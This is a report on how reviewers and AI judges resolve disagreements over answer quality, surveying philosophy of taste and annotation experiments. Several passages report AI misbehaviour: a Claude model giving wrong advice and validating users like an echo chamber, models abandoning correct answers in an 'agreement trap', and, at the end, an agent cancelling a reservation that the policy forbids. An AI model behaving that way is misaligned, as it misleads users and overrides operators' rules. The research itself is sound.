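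People can also argue from cases they already judge alike. Suppose Paula and Frank both failed an answer that correctly explained how to renew a passport but didn't mention that the old one becomes invalid as soon as you apply. To explain their verdict, Frank suggests the principle that an answer fails if it leaves out anything the reader needs to know. Paula replies that they both passed an answer about parking permits that didn't give the office's opening hours. Frank then narrows his principle to things that readers will probably discover only when it is too late. Someone who finds the office closed can come back tomorrow, but someone who applies for a passport just before a trip may be stuck at home. The narrower principle fits both verdicts and also counts against the answer that left out the deadline.

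Paula can accept the principle and fail that answer. She can look for a relevant difference, perhaps that the passport question asked what to do and the benefit question asked only who qualifies. Or she can decide that they were both wrong about the passport. The philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two fit. Nelson Goodman had earlier given a similar account of how people justify rules of inference.

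Hume recommended a similar argument against a bad critic. You state a principle, illustrate it with examples in which the critic already feels its effect, then show that it applies to the work in dispute. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, warns that such principles have exceptions. A disciple's oversized hand, for example, counts as a fault in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* but might not in a cubist painting.

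To argue like this, Paula and Frank must share some verdicts that they are reluctant to give up. Even then, they may not converge. Different principles can fit the same cases, so they might adjust different things and end up with standards that are each coherent but still different.

Frank can also ask whether Paula's judgments are consistent, even if he disagrees with some of them. Suppose she fails any answer about tax returns that leaves out the filing date. Frank thinks this is too strict because everyone knows the date, but he can still ask why she is more lenient with answers about benefits. She may have a reason, perhaps that people who file late are fined. If she has none, she should change one of her judgments.

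Appealing to consistency needs the least common ground, because Paula only has to agree that she should treat like cases alike. But Frank can't control how she makes her judgments consistent. She might pass the tax answers too, which would give him a second criterion to argue for.

### Letting experienced judges set the standard

If reviewers can't agree on a criterion, they could ask who judges best. Hume was trying to reconcile two beliefs about taste. One was that beauty exists in the minds of those who perceive it, so it seems that nobody's feeling can be wrong. The other was that some judgments are absurd, and he thought ranking the poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as a mountain.

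Hume's solution relies on differences in ability. In a story he takes from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a cask. Both like it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume thinks good critics similarly notice qualities others miss. They have delicate taste, practice, experience comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. For Hume, their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

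Hume says that an unprejudiced critic must adopt the point of view of the audience for whom the work was made, and this applies well to chatbots. A reviewer who knows the benefit rules by heart should therefore try to read the answer as someone who has never heard of them would. That might help Paula see how easily a reader could assume the answer is complete.

Hume's critics have long accused him of circular reasoning. In the version Windsor takes from the philosopher Peter Kivy, good art is what good critics approve, good critics are people with the five qualities, and people with the five qualities are those who approve good art. An agency's reasoning would be circular in the same way if it defined good answers as those its best reviewers pass, and its best reviewers as those who pass good answers.

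Windsor replies that Hume can identify some good art without the critics:

1. Some works please people over many centuries and in many countries. Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day.
2. People can study these works and draw general rules from them about which qualities please.
3. They can use the rules to test whether someone notices those qualities when they are faint or mixed with others.
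4. People who pass this test, and have the other qualities, can judge new works.

No step depends on a later one, so the argument isn't circular. (Good sense and freedom from prejudice are easier to check, because they also show in matters of fact.)

The reply is convincing, but Windsor admits it leaves a deeper problem. Hume assumes that everyone approves of the same enduring works and the same qualities in a judge. But Caravaggio went out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and didn't recover until the early twentieth, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for refusing to practise with a painting before giving his verdict. Windsor suggests that Hume's account would be more plausible if there were several "worlds" of taste, each with its own good works and good judges.

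The agency can't wait centuries, but it could find out what happened to people who used earlier answers. If it counts how many of them received the benefit, it can identify some good answers without asking any reviewer, and then check which reviewers recognize them. Frank would probably do well on this test. If the agency instead counts how many readers could correctly say whether they qualified, Paula might do just as well. So the agency has to decide what the answers are for before it can use such a test to identify good judges.

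Even Hume expected good judges to disagree about some things. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people like concise writing and others like it rich and full. When such differences came from temperament or from the customs of an age or country, he considered them blameless and thought no standard could decide between them. Two excellent reviewers could differ in this way about how chatty an answer should be.

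### Arguments that may never end

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in which each team has its own style of play. The teams keep playing, with no final on a fixed date, and each team's supporters try to persuade everyone else that theirs plays the game best. Gallie thought some concepts work like "the champions" in this example and involve "endless disputes about their proper uses on the part of their users" (quoted in Marossi, 2021).

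*When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) summarises Gallie's conditions for such a concept. It is written for medical teachers, who argue about words like "competence" and "professionalism". The concept must express a value, be complex enough that reasonable people can weight its parts differently, and remain open to revision. The people who dispute it must know that others use it differently, and they must all claim to be following the same original example. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) puts this shared example at the centre of Gallie's theory, though other interpreters play it down. Without a shared example, it would be hard to tell whether two people were disputing one concept or using the same word for two different concepts.

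Democracy is a standard example. One person may care most about the power to vote a government out, and another about equality or how much ordinary citizens take part. Gallie knew of no general rule for deciding which use is best, but he thought competition between uses could improve the concept, because each side has to answer the other.

This could happen to Paula and Frank. Suppose they both learned the job from the same clerk, whom everyone admired for how he dealt with the public. Paula says the clerk never told anyone anything false, and Frank says nobody left the counter without knowing what to do next. Paula then has to explain why the clerk always mentioned deadlines, and Frank has to explain why his answers were so short. Paula might come to distinguish harmless omissions from misleading ones, and Frank might accept a limit on how much an answer should include. Both standards would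 improve, though they would still differ.

But "a good answer about this benefit" probably isn't essentially contested, because the ministry can largely settle what counts as one by deciding what the chatbot is for. No authority could do that for democracy. A broad word like "helpful", which people apply to every kind of output, is more plausibly contested in this way. Even then, reviewers shouldn't be quick to call a dispute endless, because they may have stopped just before someone thought of a good argument.

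### Where the reasons run out

Paula may think the state should give people correct information and leave the rest to them, while Frank may think it should make sure they get what the law entitles them to. Each can give reasons, but they would then be arguing about what governments owe their citizens, and the arguments from purpose would no longer help. The ministry could rule on what they should look for in an answer, but that wouldn't show either of them to be wrong about the state.

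They may also want the same thing and still accept different trade-offs between harms. In the imaginary trial, the criterion means that 90 fewer people miss the deadline for lack of information, but 30 more miss it because the chatbot gave them the wrong date. Paula may feel it's worse for a government to mislead someone than to leave something out. Frank may think the two are equally bad, because the person loses the same amount of money either way. The criterion does more good than harm as long as misleading one person is less than 90 / 30 = 3 times as bad as leaving one uninformed. If Paula considers it five times as bad, she should reject the criterion.

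Frank can still question Paula's five. If she says that a wrong date makes people distrust everything else the ministry tells them, he can ask for evidence. If she recently approved a change that misled one person for every four it informed, he can ask why she accepted that change and not this one. But each may be able to answer all the other's questions. If so, Paula's five and Frank's one are both consistent with everything else they believe, and neither has a further reason that the other must accept.

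Even then, they disagree only when the ratio of people helped to people misled is between one and five. If the developers kept the dates more current, so that the chatbot misled 10 people instead of 30, the ratio would be nine and Paula would accept the criterion too.

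## Experiments in which raters discuss their disagreements

Several research teams have asked people who labelled the same text differently to exchange reasons. The texts were sentences, product reviews and online comments rather than a chatbot's answers, but the raters were in much the same position as the imaginary Paula and Frank, who read the same words and reached opposite verdicts.

### Tasks with an official answer

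The earliest of these experiments used questions that had an official answer. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether a sentence shows that a certain person lived in a certain place. Workers could assume that national officials had lived in the country they served, but not that other people lived where they worked, and they couldn't use anything they knew from outside the sentence. One question was whether a sentence that mentioned Bush and "his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice" showed that he had lived in the United States. A worker who wrote "He was president" gave a poor argument, because it relied on outside knowledge. Another worker pointed out that a man with a secretary of state must be the president, which meant that the rule about national officials applied.

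In an experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, workers gave an answer, wrote a justification, read someone else's argument for the opposite answer, and could then switch, all without talking to each other. On ten hard sentences, the 116 workers who did this got 71% right, compared with 59% for 51 workers who only answered. The workers who had to justify their answers were already getting 66% right before they reconsidered, so more than half of the difference was there by then. Having to explain an answer may make people more careful, but the researchers couldn't rule out that a different sort of worker had stayed for the longer task.

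Arguments also led some workers away from the right answer. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. For the main experiment, the researchers picked arguments by the most accurate workers from an earlier run, which they could do only because they knew the answers. In another test, they wrote some of the arguments themselves. Workers who read these better-written arguments changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for workers who read other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be correct.

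Still, arguing worked better than voting. A majority vote got only 58% of the sentences right, because on some of them the majority was wrong and adding voters didn't help. The full system, which selected workers who wrote more complex justifications and gave more weight to reliable workers, got 84% right.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who had given different answers and let them respond to each other in a chat window. Before the chats, workers learned to recognise a good argument. The researchers also rewrote the guidelines as five short, named rules that workers could cite, for example by writing that Louisiana isn't a country and "NonCountry" therefore applies. On much the same task as before, these conversations raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while showing workers a single opposing argument raised it by 6.8. Each conversation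 took nearly four minutes of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds for the single argument.

The most striking result comes from a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames, in which discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Twelve workers each answered seven puzzles, so the number of correct answers rose from 56 to 83 out of 84. Players look for the one word that is related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. For example, the words might be "business", "card" and "knot", with "suit" and "tie" as positive clues and "corporation" and "speed" as negative ones. Each word is related to a positive clue (business suit, suit of cards, tie a knot), but a business is a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card".

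Chen and colleagues made sure that each puzzle had a single best answer by testing it on expert players, who all agreed. The puzzles were well suited to discussion because a worker who had overlooked the nautical meaning of "knot" could see the mistake as soon as someone pointed it out. However, the puzzles had no comparison group, and most workers had several discussions with different partners, so the figures don't show what a single conversation would achieve.

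The researchers also read the transcripts to see why workers changed their answers. On the task about where people lived, they attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules, and 3% to agreement on what part of the question meant. They had no category for workers who changed their minds about what an answer should achieve, and didn't need one, because the rules had already settled that. Paula and Frank's dispute would be like this if the ministry had a rule about deadlines and one of them had forgotten it.

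### Letting raters call a dispute irresolvable

Both experiments assumed that every dispute had a correct outcome. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018). They recruited 316 American workers for two tasks. The relation task was again to judge whether a sentence showed that someone had lived, or in some cases died, in a place. The sarcasm task was to judge whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. For this task, the researchers gave no definition of sarcasm and chose 40 short reviews on which five earlier readers had split three to two.

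The experiment had four stages, which began an hour apart:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone, highlighted their evidence and predicted whether others would agree.
2. Software put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They used invented names, and each had to write at least one comment in a group chat.
3. They discussed the text again. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement.
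4. They saw the others' final answers and explained why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

Some workers dropped out, which left 308 usable groups, 206 with two people against one and 102 with one against one. Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. If all three chose "irresolvable", the dispute still counted as unresolved.

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the probability of resolution for a group that would otherwise have had a 50% chance.

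| Factor | Coefficient | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone blames a subjective case | −2.16 | 10% |
| Everyone blames contradictory evidence | −1.48 | 19% |
| Everyone blames a fuzzy definition | −1.45 | 19% |
| The least active member writes as much as the most active, instead of almost nothing | −1.49 | 18% |
| Two against one, instead of one against one | −0.67 | 34% |
| Sarcasm task, instead of relation task | +0.61 (not significant) | 65% |

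For the first three rows, the model uses the share of the group that gave each reason. If only one worker in three called the case subjective, a 50% chance would fall to about 33%.

A case was "subjective" if people's answers would depend heavily on their preferences and taste, which is close to what this report calls a difference in standards. A definition was "fuzzy" if people might have different definitions in mind. Workers who noticed such a difference still had to label every review as sarcastic or not sarcastic, and they had no authority to decide which meaning the label should have. Their disagreement could therefore persist even though it seems to be a verbal dispute, which by Chalmers's account should end once people notice the two meanings. Reviewers who discover that they use "pass" differently are in the same position if they must still give a single verdict.

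The last row is surprising because the sarcasm task was supposed to be the subjective one. But it doesn't show that people settle disputes about sarcasm as easily as disputes about where someone lived, because the model compares groups that gave the same reasons for their disagreement. After the discussion, 43% of workers on the sarcasm task blamed a fuzzy definition and 23% blamed contradictory evidence, compared with 28% and 11% on the relation task. Both reasons are associated with failure to resolve the disagreement, so once the model accounts for them, the task itself may explain little more. Workers' comments also suggest that a written definition helped. Some workers on the relation task said they settled their disagreement by looking up what "lived in" meant, while workers on the sarcasm task complained that they had no instructions to look up.

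The first three rows are hard to interpret because workers were asked for reasons after the discussion, when they could tell from the chat how it had gone. Someone who has just failed to persuade two strangers may well decide that the case was a matter of taste, while someone who has succeeded may remember that the others had missed a detail. The reason they gave would then be a result of the failure, not its cause. Workers who expected disagreement had also named its likely causes before the discussion, so a better test would be whether those predictions also correlate with failure. The model uses only the later answers, but the data needed for that test are public.

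### Did the discussions make people more accurate?

Schaekermann and colleagues could check accuracy for only 25 of their 80 texts, all from the relation task. On these, workers were significantly more accurate after discussion than before. The researchers also tried two versions without discussion. In one, 24 workers reconsidered their answers. In the other, 26 workers first saw how the others in their group had voted, but not why. Neither version made a detectable difference.

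The workers seem to have needed each other's reasons, unlike the ideal reasoners in Aumann's theorem and the work that followed it, who can learn a great deal from each other's estimates alone. But the two comparison groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers left out everyone who switched to "irresolvable", because that answer was neither right nor wrong. If the least certain workers chose it, the rest would look more accurate even if nobody had learned anything. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the data for 21 of the sentences and found that accuracy rose only from 47.16% to 48.86%. But these figures include labels that nobody had discussed, so they understate the effect of discussion on the people who took part.

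Among groups that reached agreement, those that blamed missing context were more likely to be right. This makes sense because the guidelines told workers not to fill gaps with guesses, and workers have to notice a gap before they can apply that rule. Groups that said the case needed more expertise were more likely to be wrong. They may have sensed that they didn't know enough but agreed on an answer anyway.

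The sarcasm task had no correct answers to check against. If three workers end up agreeing that a review is sarcastic, the researchers can record a resolution, but they can't say whether the discussion improved anyone's judgment. Even on the relation task, answers are correct only according to the official guidelines. It is sensible for a worker to infer that a mayor must have lived in the city she ran, but this counts as an error because the people who wrote the guidelines had already chosen a stricter standard for what a sentence can show.

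The agency would have the same problem with Paula and Frank. It could measure whether talking made them more accurate about what the eligibility rules say. But to measure whether talking made them more accurate in judging answers that omit a deadline, it would first have to decide whether deadlines count, which would itself settle the dispute.

### Persuaded or just giving way

Jafari and colleagues worried that a long discussion would make their psychiatrists conform, but they never held one. Experiments in which raters did discuss their disagreements provide some evidence about conformity, but that evidence is harder to interpret than it first appears.

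In the 2018 study, groups were more likely to resolve a dispute when one member did most of the writing than when members wrote about equally much. Among groups that agreed and whose answers the researchers could check, the lopsided ones were also more likely to be right. Perhaps one member had spotted something and explained it, and the others needed only a few words to accept it, though talkative members may also have worn others down. Equal contributions may be a sign of a hard case, in which everybody has something to say. Counting words can't distinguish someone who was convinced from someone who gave up, so a researcher would have to read the conversations.

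Schaekermann and colleagues also tested whether groups tended to follow their initial majority. About half of the groups that started with two against one ended up agreeing with the majority, and the researchers concluded that their design discouraged groupthink. The test is weaker than it sounds, because the other half includes both groups that the dissenter won over and groups that stayed divided. The result could have been the same even if no dissenter had ever persuaded anyone.

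The design did protect dissenters in several ways. Workers used invented names, chose their final answers privately, and could answer "irresolvable". The bonus, however, encouraged agreement. Workers earned $1 for each stage and could earn another 50 cents for each dispute in which everyone in the group gave the expert answer. A dissenter who held out could therefore cost all three workers their bonus, unless the experts also considered the case irresolvable. Few cases had an expert answer, so the researchers ultimately paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

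Experts, too, may change their judgments to agree with one another. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists sort 1,920 half-minute stretches of medical recordings into five stages of sleep. The technologists disagreed about 29% of the stretches. They then met in person to discuss 30 of the disputed ones, with no time limit. They could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

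Some of these disputes were easy to settle. For example, the technologists had set their screens to different scales, so the same wave could look different to each. Three disputes disappeared as soon as the group agreed on an earlier stretch of the same recording. Others concerned stretches that contained more than one stage, where the technologists had to decide which was dominant.

But the group's decisions didn't reflect the three technologists' original labels equally. The kappa between a technologist's original labels and the group's decisions was 0.63 and 0.50 for two of them, but 0.02 for the third, which is about the agreement expected by chance. Yet over all 1,920 stretches, the third technologist had agreed with the other two almost as well as they agreed with each other. The third may have been wrong about most of these 30 cases and recognised it when the others explained, or may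 have been the most willing to give way. The researchers had no independent record of which stage the sleepers were really in, so the numbers fit both explanations.

To help distinguish persuasion from giving way, the researchers could ask each technologist to label the same stretches again a few weeks later, alone. Someone who was persuaded should keep the new label, while someone who only gave way may go back to the old one. The agency could do the same with Frank if he changed his verdict at the end of a long meeting with his manager.

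### Agreeing on a rule for the next case

People who have been persuaded should also judge new cases differently. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving their workers new questions to answer alone. On the relation task, workers who had taken part in discussions got 73.9% right, compared with 66.7% for workers who had exchanged no arguments, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

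In *Judgment Sieve*, discussion is meant to produce a rule instead of a verdict. Raters first give each item a range of scores they would accept. Suppose Paula and Frank rate an online comment's toxicity from 0 to 10. If both give it a range of 2 to 8, neither is sure how toxic it is. If Paula gives it 1 to 2 and Frank gives it 8 to 9, both are sure and they disagree. The method supplies more context for the first kind of item, such as the comment it replied to, and sends only the second kind to discussion.

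Groups of two or three then discussed a contested item and wrote a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The instructions said that there was no single correct guideline, so people could agree on a standard without claiming that it had been right all along. In a practice task about the size of round objects, for example, a group could decide to compare only the circles and ignore thickness, or decide that whatever took up more space was bigger. One group decided that opposites such as "good" and "evil" count as similar words. Another decided that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic.

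The researchers gave these guidelines to new workers who had taken no part in the discussions. Disagreement about the most disputed tenth of items fell by 22.2% for the similarity of words and by 11.2% for the toxicity of comments. That tenth was only five items per task, and some drop is likely whenever researchers remeasure the most extreme cases. But disagreement about the same items did not fall significantly when workers received extra context instead of guidelines, which suggests that the guidelines made some difference.

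Across all items, the guidelines had no significant effect on disagreement, which rose slightly on average. A rule that settles one case can cause new arguments elsewhere, since people may disagree about whether a statement is condescending or whether two words name a cause and its effect. Choosing a remedy to suit each item gave better averages than applying one remedy to all items, but the improvement was not significant either.

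On the most contested word pairs, the guidelines also made workers less certain, and they accepted a wider range of scores. The researchers suspect that the workers became aware of ways to compare words that they would otherwise have ignored. The added uncertainty may be a kind of progress. If Frank learned from Paula that people can reasonably read an answer as only about eligibility, he might still fail it but be less sure that anyone who passes it is careless.

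The experiment shows that a discussion among a few people can affect how strangers judge the same item, at least when the group writes down what it decided. It doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. The new workers may have followed the guidelines because the job required it, and nobody asked them whether they would have chosen those guidelines themselves.

### Talking to an AI model instead

Live discussion is slow and expensive because all the raters have to be online together. Khadar and colleagues instead had each rater discuss their answers with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku. Each of 133 participants labelled one sarcasm review and one relation sentence from the 2018 study. The model then asked for evidence, pointed out gaps in the reasoning and invited them to consider other readings. The researchers instructed it to help participants examine their own view rather than argue for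 a different one.

The accuracy of the relation labels rose from 53.52% to 64.79% on the 21 sentences with official answers that the researchers analysed. There were only 71 labels, so the number of correct ones went from 38 to 46. Khadar and colleagues compare this favourably with the much smaller gain in the 2018 data, but they didn't assign people at random to talk to the model or to each other. The 2018 figures also include labels that were never discussed, while every label in the new study was.

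The model may have raised accuracy partly by accident. It sometimes gave participants the incorrect advice that a sentence had to state a relation explicitly, not just imply it, and some people changed their labels as a result. The most common error at the start was to label a relation where there was none under the guidelines, so even bad advice would have corrected more errors than it caused if it made people more reluctant to label one. The researchers report that the model cleared up misunderstandings of the task more often than it created them, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

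On the sarcasm task, only about 6% of labels changed, compared with about 24% on the relation task. In the 2018 data, 11% of the sarcasm labels changed, but the difference between the studies was not significant. Across both tasks, the share of labels participants were very sure about rose from about 58% to 85%. Some of this increased confidence was justified on the relation task, because more of the labels were correct, but there was no way to tell whether it was justified on the sarcasm task.

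The increase may have come partly from the model's encouragement. The model most often sent messages approving of the participant's reasoning, and several people said they felt validated. One complained that it was like an echo chamber. If Paula and Frank each talked to such a model separately, both might be able to explain their own standard more clearly and feel more certain that it was the right one. That could help them prepare for a discussion, but they wouldn't hear each other's reasons. The study provides little evidence about whether people with different standards can come to agree, because its participants never met anyone who disagreed with them.

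*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, studies discussions between AI models. It uses 620 expert-level exam questions on which exactly one of two models had the right answer. The two models discussed each question and could switch answers. A weaker model then read the discussion and chose the final answer.

The models ended up agreeing on about 98% of the questions, and the weaker model nearly always accepted their agreed answer. Its answers were right 62.1% of the time on average. When the two models had to defend fixed positions in a debate, it was right only 49.2% of the time, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. But always using the answer of whichever of the two models was stronger overall would have done slightly better than the discussions, at 64.6%.

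The researchers call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on the wrong answer. This happened with some models because they changed their answers too readily. About half of GPT-4o's changes were from a wrong answer to the right one, but another 36% were from the right answer to a wrong one. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, its discussions with Claude Sonnet 4 led the weaker model to the right answer only about 38% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to talk out of a correct answer.

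The researchers could detect these traps because they had an answer key. If the two models had been discussing whether a chatbot may leave out a deadline, there would have been no answer key, and the researchers would have seen only the 98% agreement.

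## Writing the standard down

If the agency wants something like an answer key for deadlines, someone has to write it. Suppose someone adds this line to the review form: "An answer about who qualifies for a benefit must state the application deadline." Paula and Frank can both look for a date, find none, and fail the answer. Paula may still think the rule is bad, but she can take that up with whoever wrote the form, and the reviewers can go on to the next answer without settling it.

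Once a criterion is written down, people who disagree about an answer can ask separately whether the answer meets the criterion and whether the criterion belongs on the form. They can usually settle the first question by reading the answer. The second is as hard to settle as before, but they only have to argue about it once.

### One view or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions for raters. Under *prescriptive* guidelines, raters apply one view, whatever they think themselves, while under *descriptive* guidelines they give their own views. A social media company that trains a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, and a researcher who studies what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. If a team hasn't chosen between them, nobody knows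 whether a label reflects a policy or the rater's own view.

The choice also determines how to interpret a disagreement. If raters are giving their own views, a disagreement may be what the researcher wants to find, though it may also be a rater's mistake. If they are all applying one view, a disagreement is a problem for the team to fix, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

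Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 people. They asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the other two whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Both of these groups received a short definition, and one also received detailed guidelines.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
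| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

With detailed guidelines, two people disagreed about roughly one post in 16, compared with one in four in the other groups. The short definition seems to have made no difference. An agency that tells its reviewers only that answers must be "accurate and complete" is probably helping them about as little.

As with the clinicians who rated conversations about suicide risk, the high agreement shows that people can apply a view, but they may not have adopted it.

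### Making a rubric

A first draft rarely produces agreement like that, so teams usually go through several steps:

1. Someone drafts the criteria, preferably as questions with yes or no answers and after reading some real outputs.
2. Two or more people rate the same sample alone. It helps if they also record which criterion decided each verdict, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. Otherwise nobody can trace a disagreement back to the line of the rubric that caused it.
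3. They compare their ratings criterion by criterion and discuss the cases that split them. They are looking for the words that allowed both readings, so neither has to talk the other into a verdict.
4. They revise the text, much as the groups in *Judgment Sieve* wrote guidelines for contested items.
5. People rate again, alone. New outputs make a better test than old ones, which the raters may remember. It is better still to include someone who missed the discussion and has only the text to go by.

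Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, show why the newcomer matters. They held workshops with 27 people, who were either blind and low-vision people in the UK or residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants looked at pictures of six objects, such as a guide cane and the white and gold Kasavu saree, and said which pictures could represent the object to the public and why. The researchers turned these comments into yes-or-no criteria, all of which an image had to meet to pass. For each object, a researcher who had run the workshops then labelled 50 new images, and a colleague who had not met the participants labelled the same images from the written criteria.

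Their final labels matched on 64% of the guide canes and on 100% of the pictures of the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because none of the 50 boats met every criterion and both annotators failed them all. The workshop researcher passed 40% of the canes, which left much more to disagree about.

When the annotators compared notes, they found that some criteria only needed rewording. One required a cane to "have sections that are a white color". The newcomer took this to mean at least two white sections, but the rubric's author had meant that one was enough. Writing "at least one section" would remove the ambiguity.

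The rule that a saree must not have "heavy embellishment" was harder, and the annotators agreed on it for only 58% of the images. The newcomer allowed no embellishment. The rubric's author remembered that the participants had been happy with patterns woven into the gold border and had objected only to additions on the rest of the saree. Readers couldn't have learned this from the rule, but the author could add this exception because the participants had discussed borders. But the annotators also disagreed about whether a cane's pattern was "too decorative", and the participants may never have set a limit for canes that anyone could write down.

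### Finding the criteria by looking

Drafting a standard is difficult because people often don't know their own criteria until they see an output that breaks them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners evaluate a language model that picked out names, such as those of brands, in 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

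Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes *criteria drift*, and conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before people start judging.

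Outputs can also show that two people mean different things by the same criterion. All the participants had a rule against hashtags. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades.

The study had only nine participants, all working on someone else's task, and some of the drift may just have been people learning the job. They may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised they had never needed the stricter rule, or because they got used to a model that kept breaking it. Their grades would look the same either way, so the team has to ask what the list of names is for. If Frank stops failing answers without a deadline after reading 200 of them, the agency should ask him the same sort of question.

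Drift also makes old grades unreliable. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with grades already given. A team that changes a criterion halfway through should regrade the first half.

Some experts may have criteria that they can't put into words at all. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding the criteria the expert said they used. Adding the criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts, by between 0.8 and 13.3 percentage points, and better for only one.

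Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit, which is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. The experts described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also have been bad at using the descriptions, since it matched only 20% to 39% of the scores even without them. Two of the drops are also so small that one changed score could explain each. A better test would be to give one expert's criteria to another expert and see whether their scores became closer.

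About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so it is weak evidence. But it suggests that a one-point gap between two experts may be noise.

### Judges who read the same text

AI developers also write standards for how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 responses by OpenAI models complied with it. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42.

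Strictness explains part of this. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, and OpenAI's o3 flagged about 36%. But if Claude had only set a higher bar, the two would have disagreed on about 13% of the responses, and they disagreed on 32%. (This assumes that the agreement figures also count each response as simply flagged or not.)

One of their disagreements closely resembles Paula and Frank's. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote a detailed one. o3 judged that the curriculum complied with the Spec because nothing in it was false. Claude judged that it didn't, because leaving out two well-established theories made it less factually accurate. Both had read the Spec's accuracy requirement, but they differed over whether an omission can break it. o3 was stricter in another case, judging that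 an explanation of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer, while Claude judged it fine without one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. They generated the test questions to force a choice between two values, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests. Whoever maintains the text can still learn from the disagreements, and could add an example about omissions.

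If two parts of a text conflict, a clarification won't help, and someone has to decide which part comes first. By majority vote, the judges flagged all five OpenAI models' responses as breaking the rules in 9.7% of the scenarios where those models behaved very differently from one another, compared with 0.7% where they behaved alike. If five different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could have followed them. In one example, a principle of assuming that users have good intentions conflicts with restrictions on risky information.

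Judges can also agree about which outputs are better and disagree about how good they are. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, three AI judges ranked the outputs in the same order, but their average scores were 3.10, 3.20 and 4.17 out of 5. *SpecEval* (2025) found similar differences when AI judges scored models against developers' specifications. Gemini 2.0 Flash was lenient with nearly every model, and GPT-4.1 tended to be strict. A team that only wants to pick the better of two chatbots can ignore these differences, but when a team sets a minimum score for release, the choice of judge may decide whether the chatbot passes.

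A written criterion turns a dispute about quality into a factual one only if people can check whether the output meets it. In *GIM* (2026), AI judges agreed most on quantitative reasoning (kappa 0.868), where they could verify the answer, and least on subjective constraints (0.682).

### Three meanings of success

A judge can be very consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Im (2026) studied this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. In one conversation, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly.

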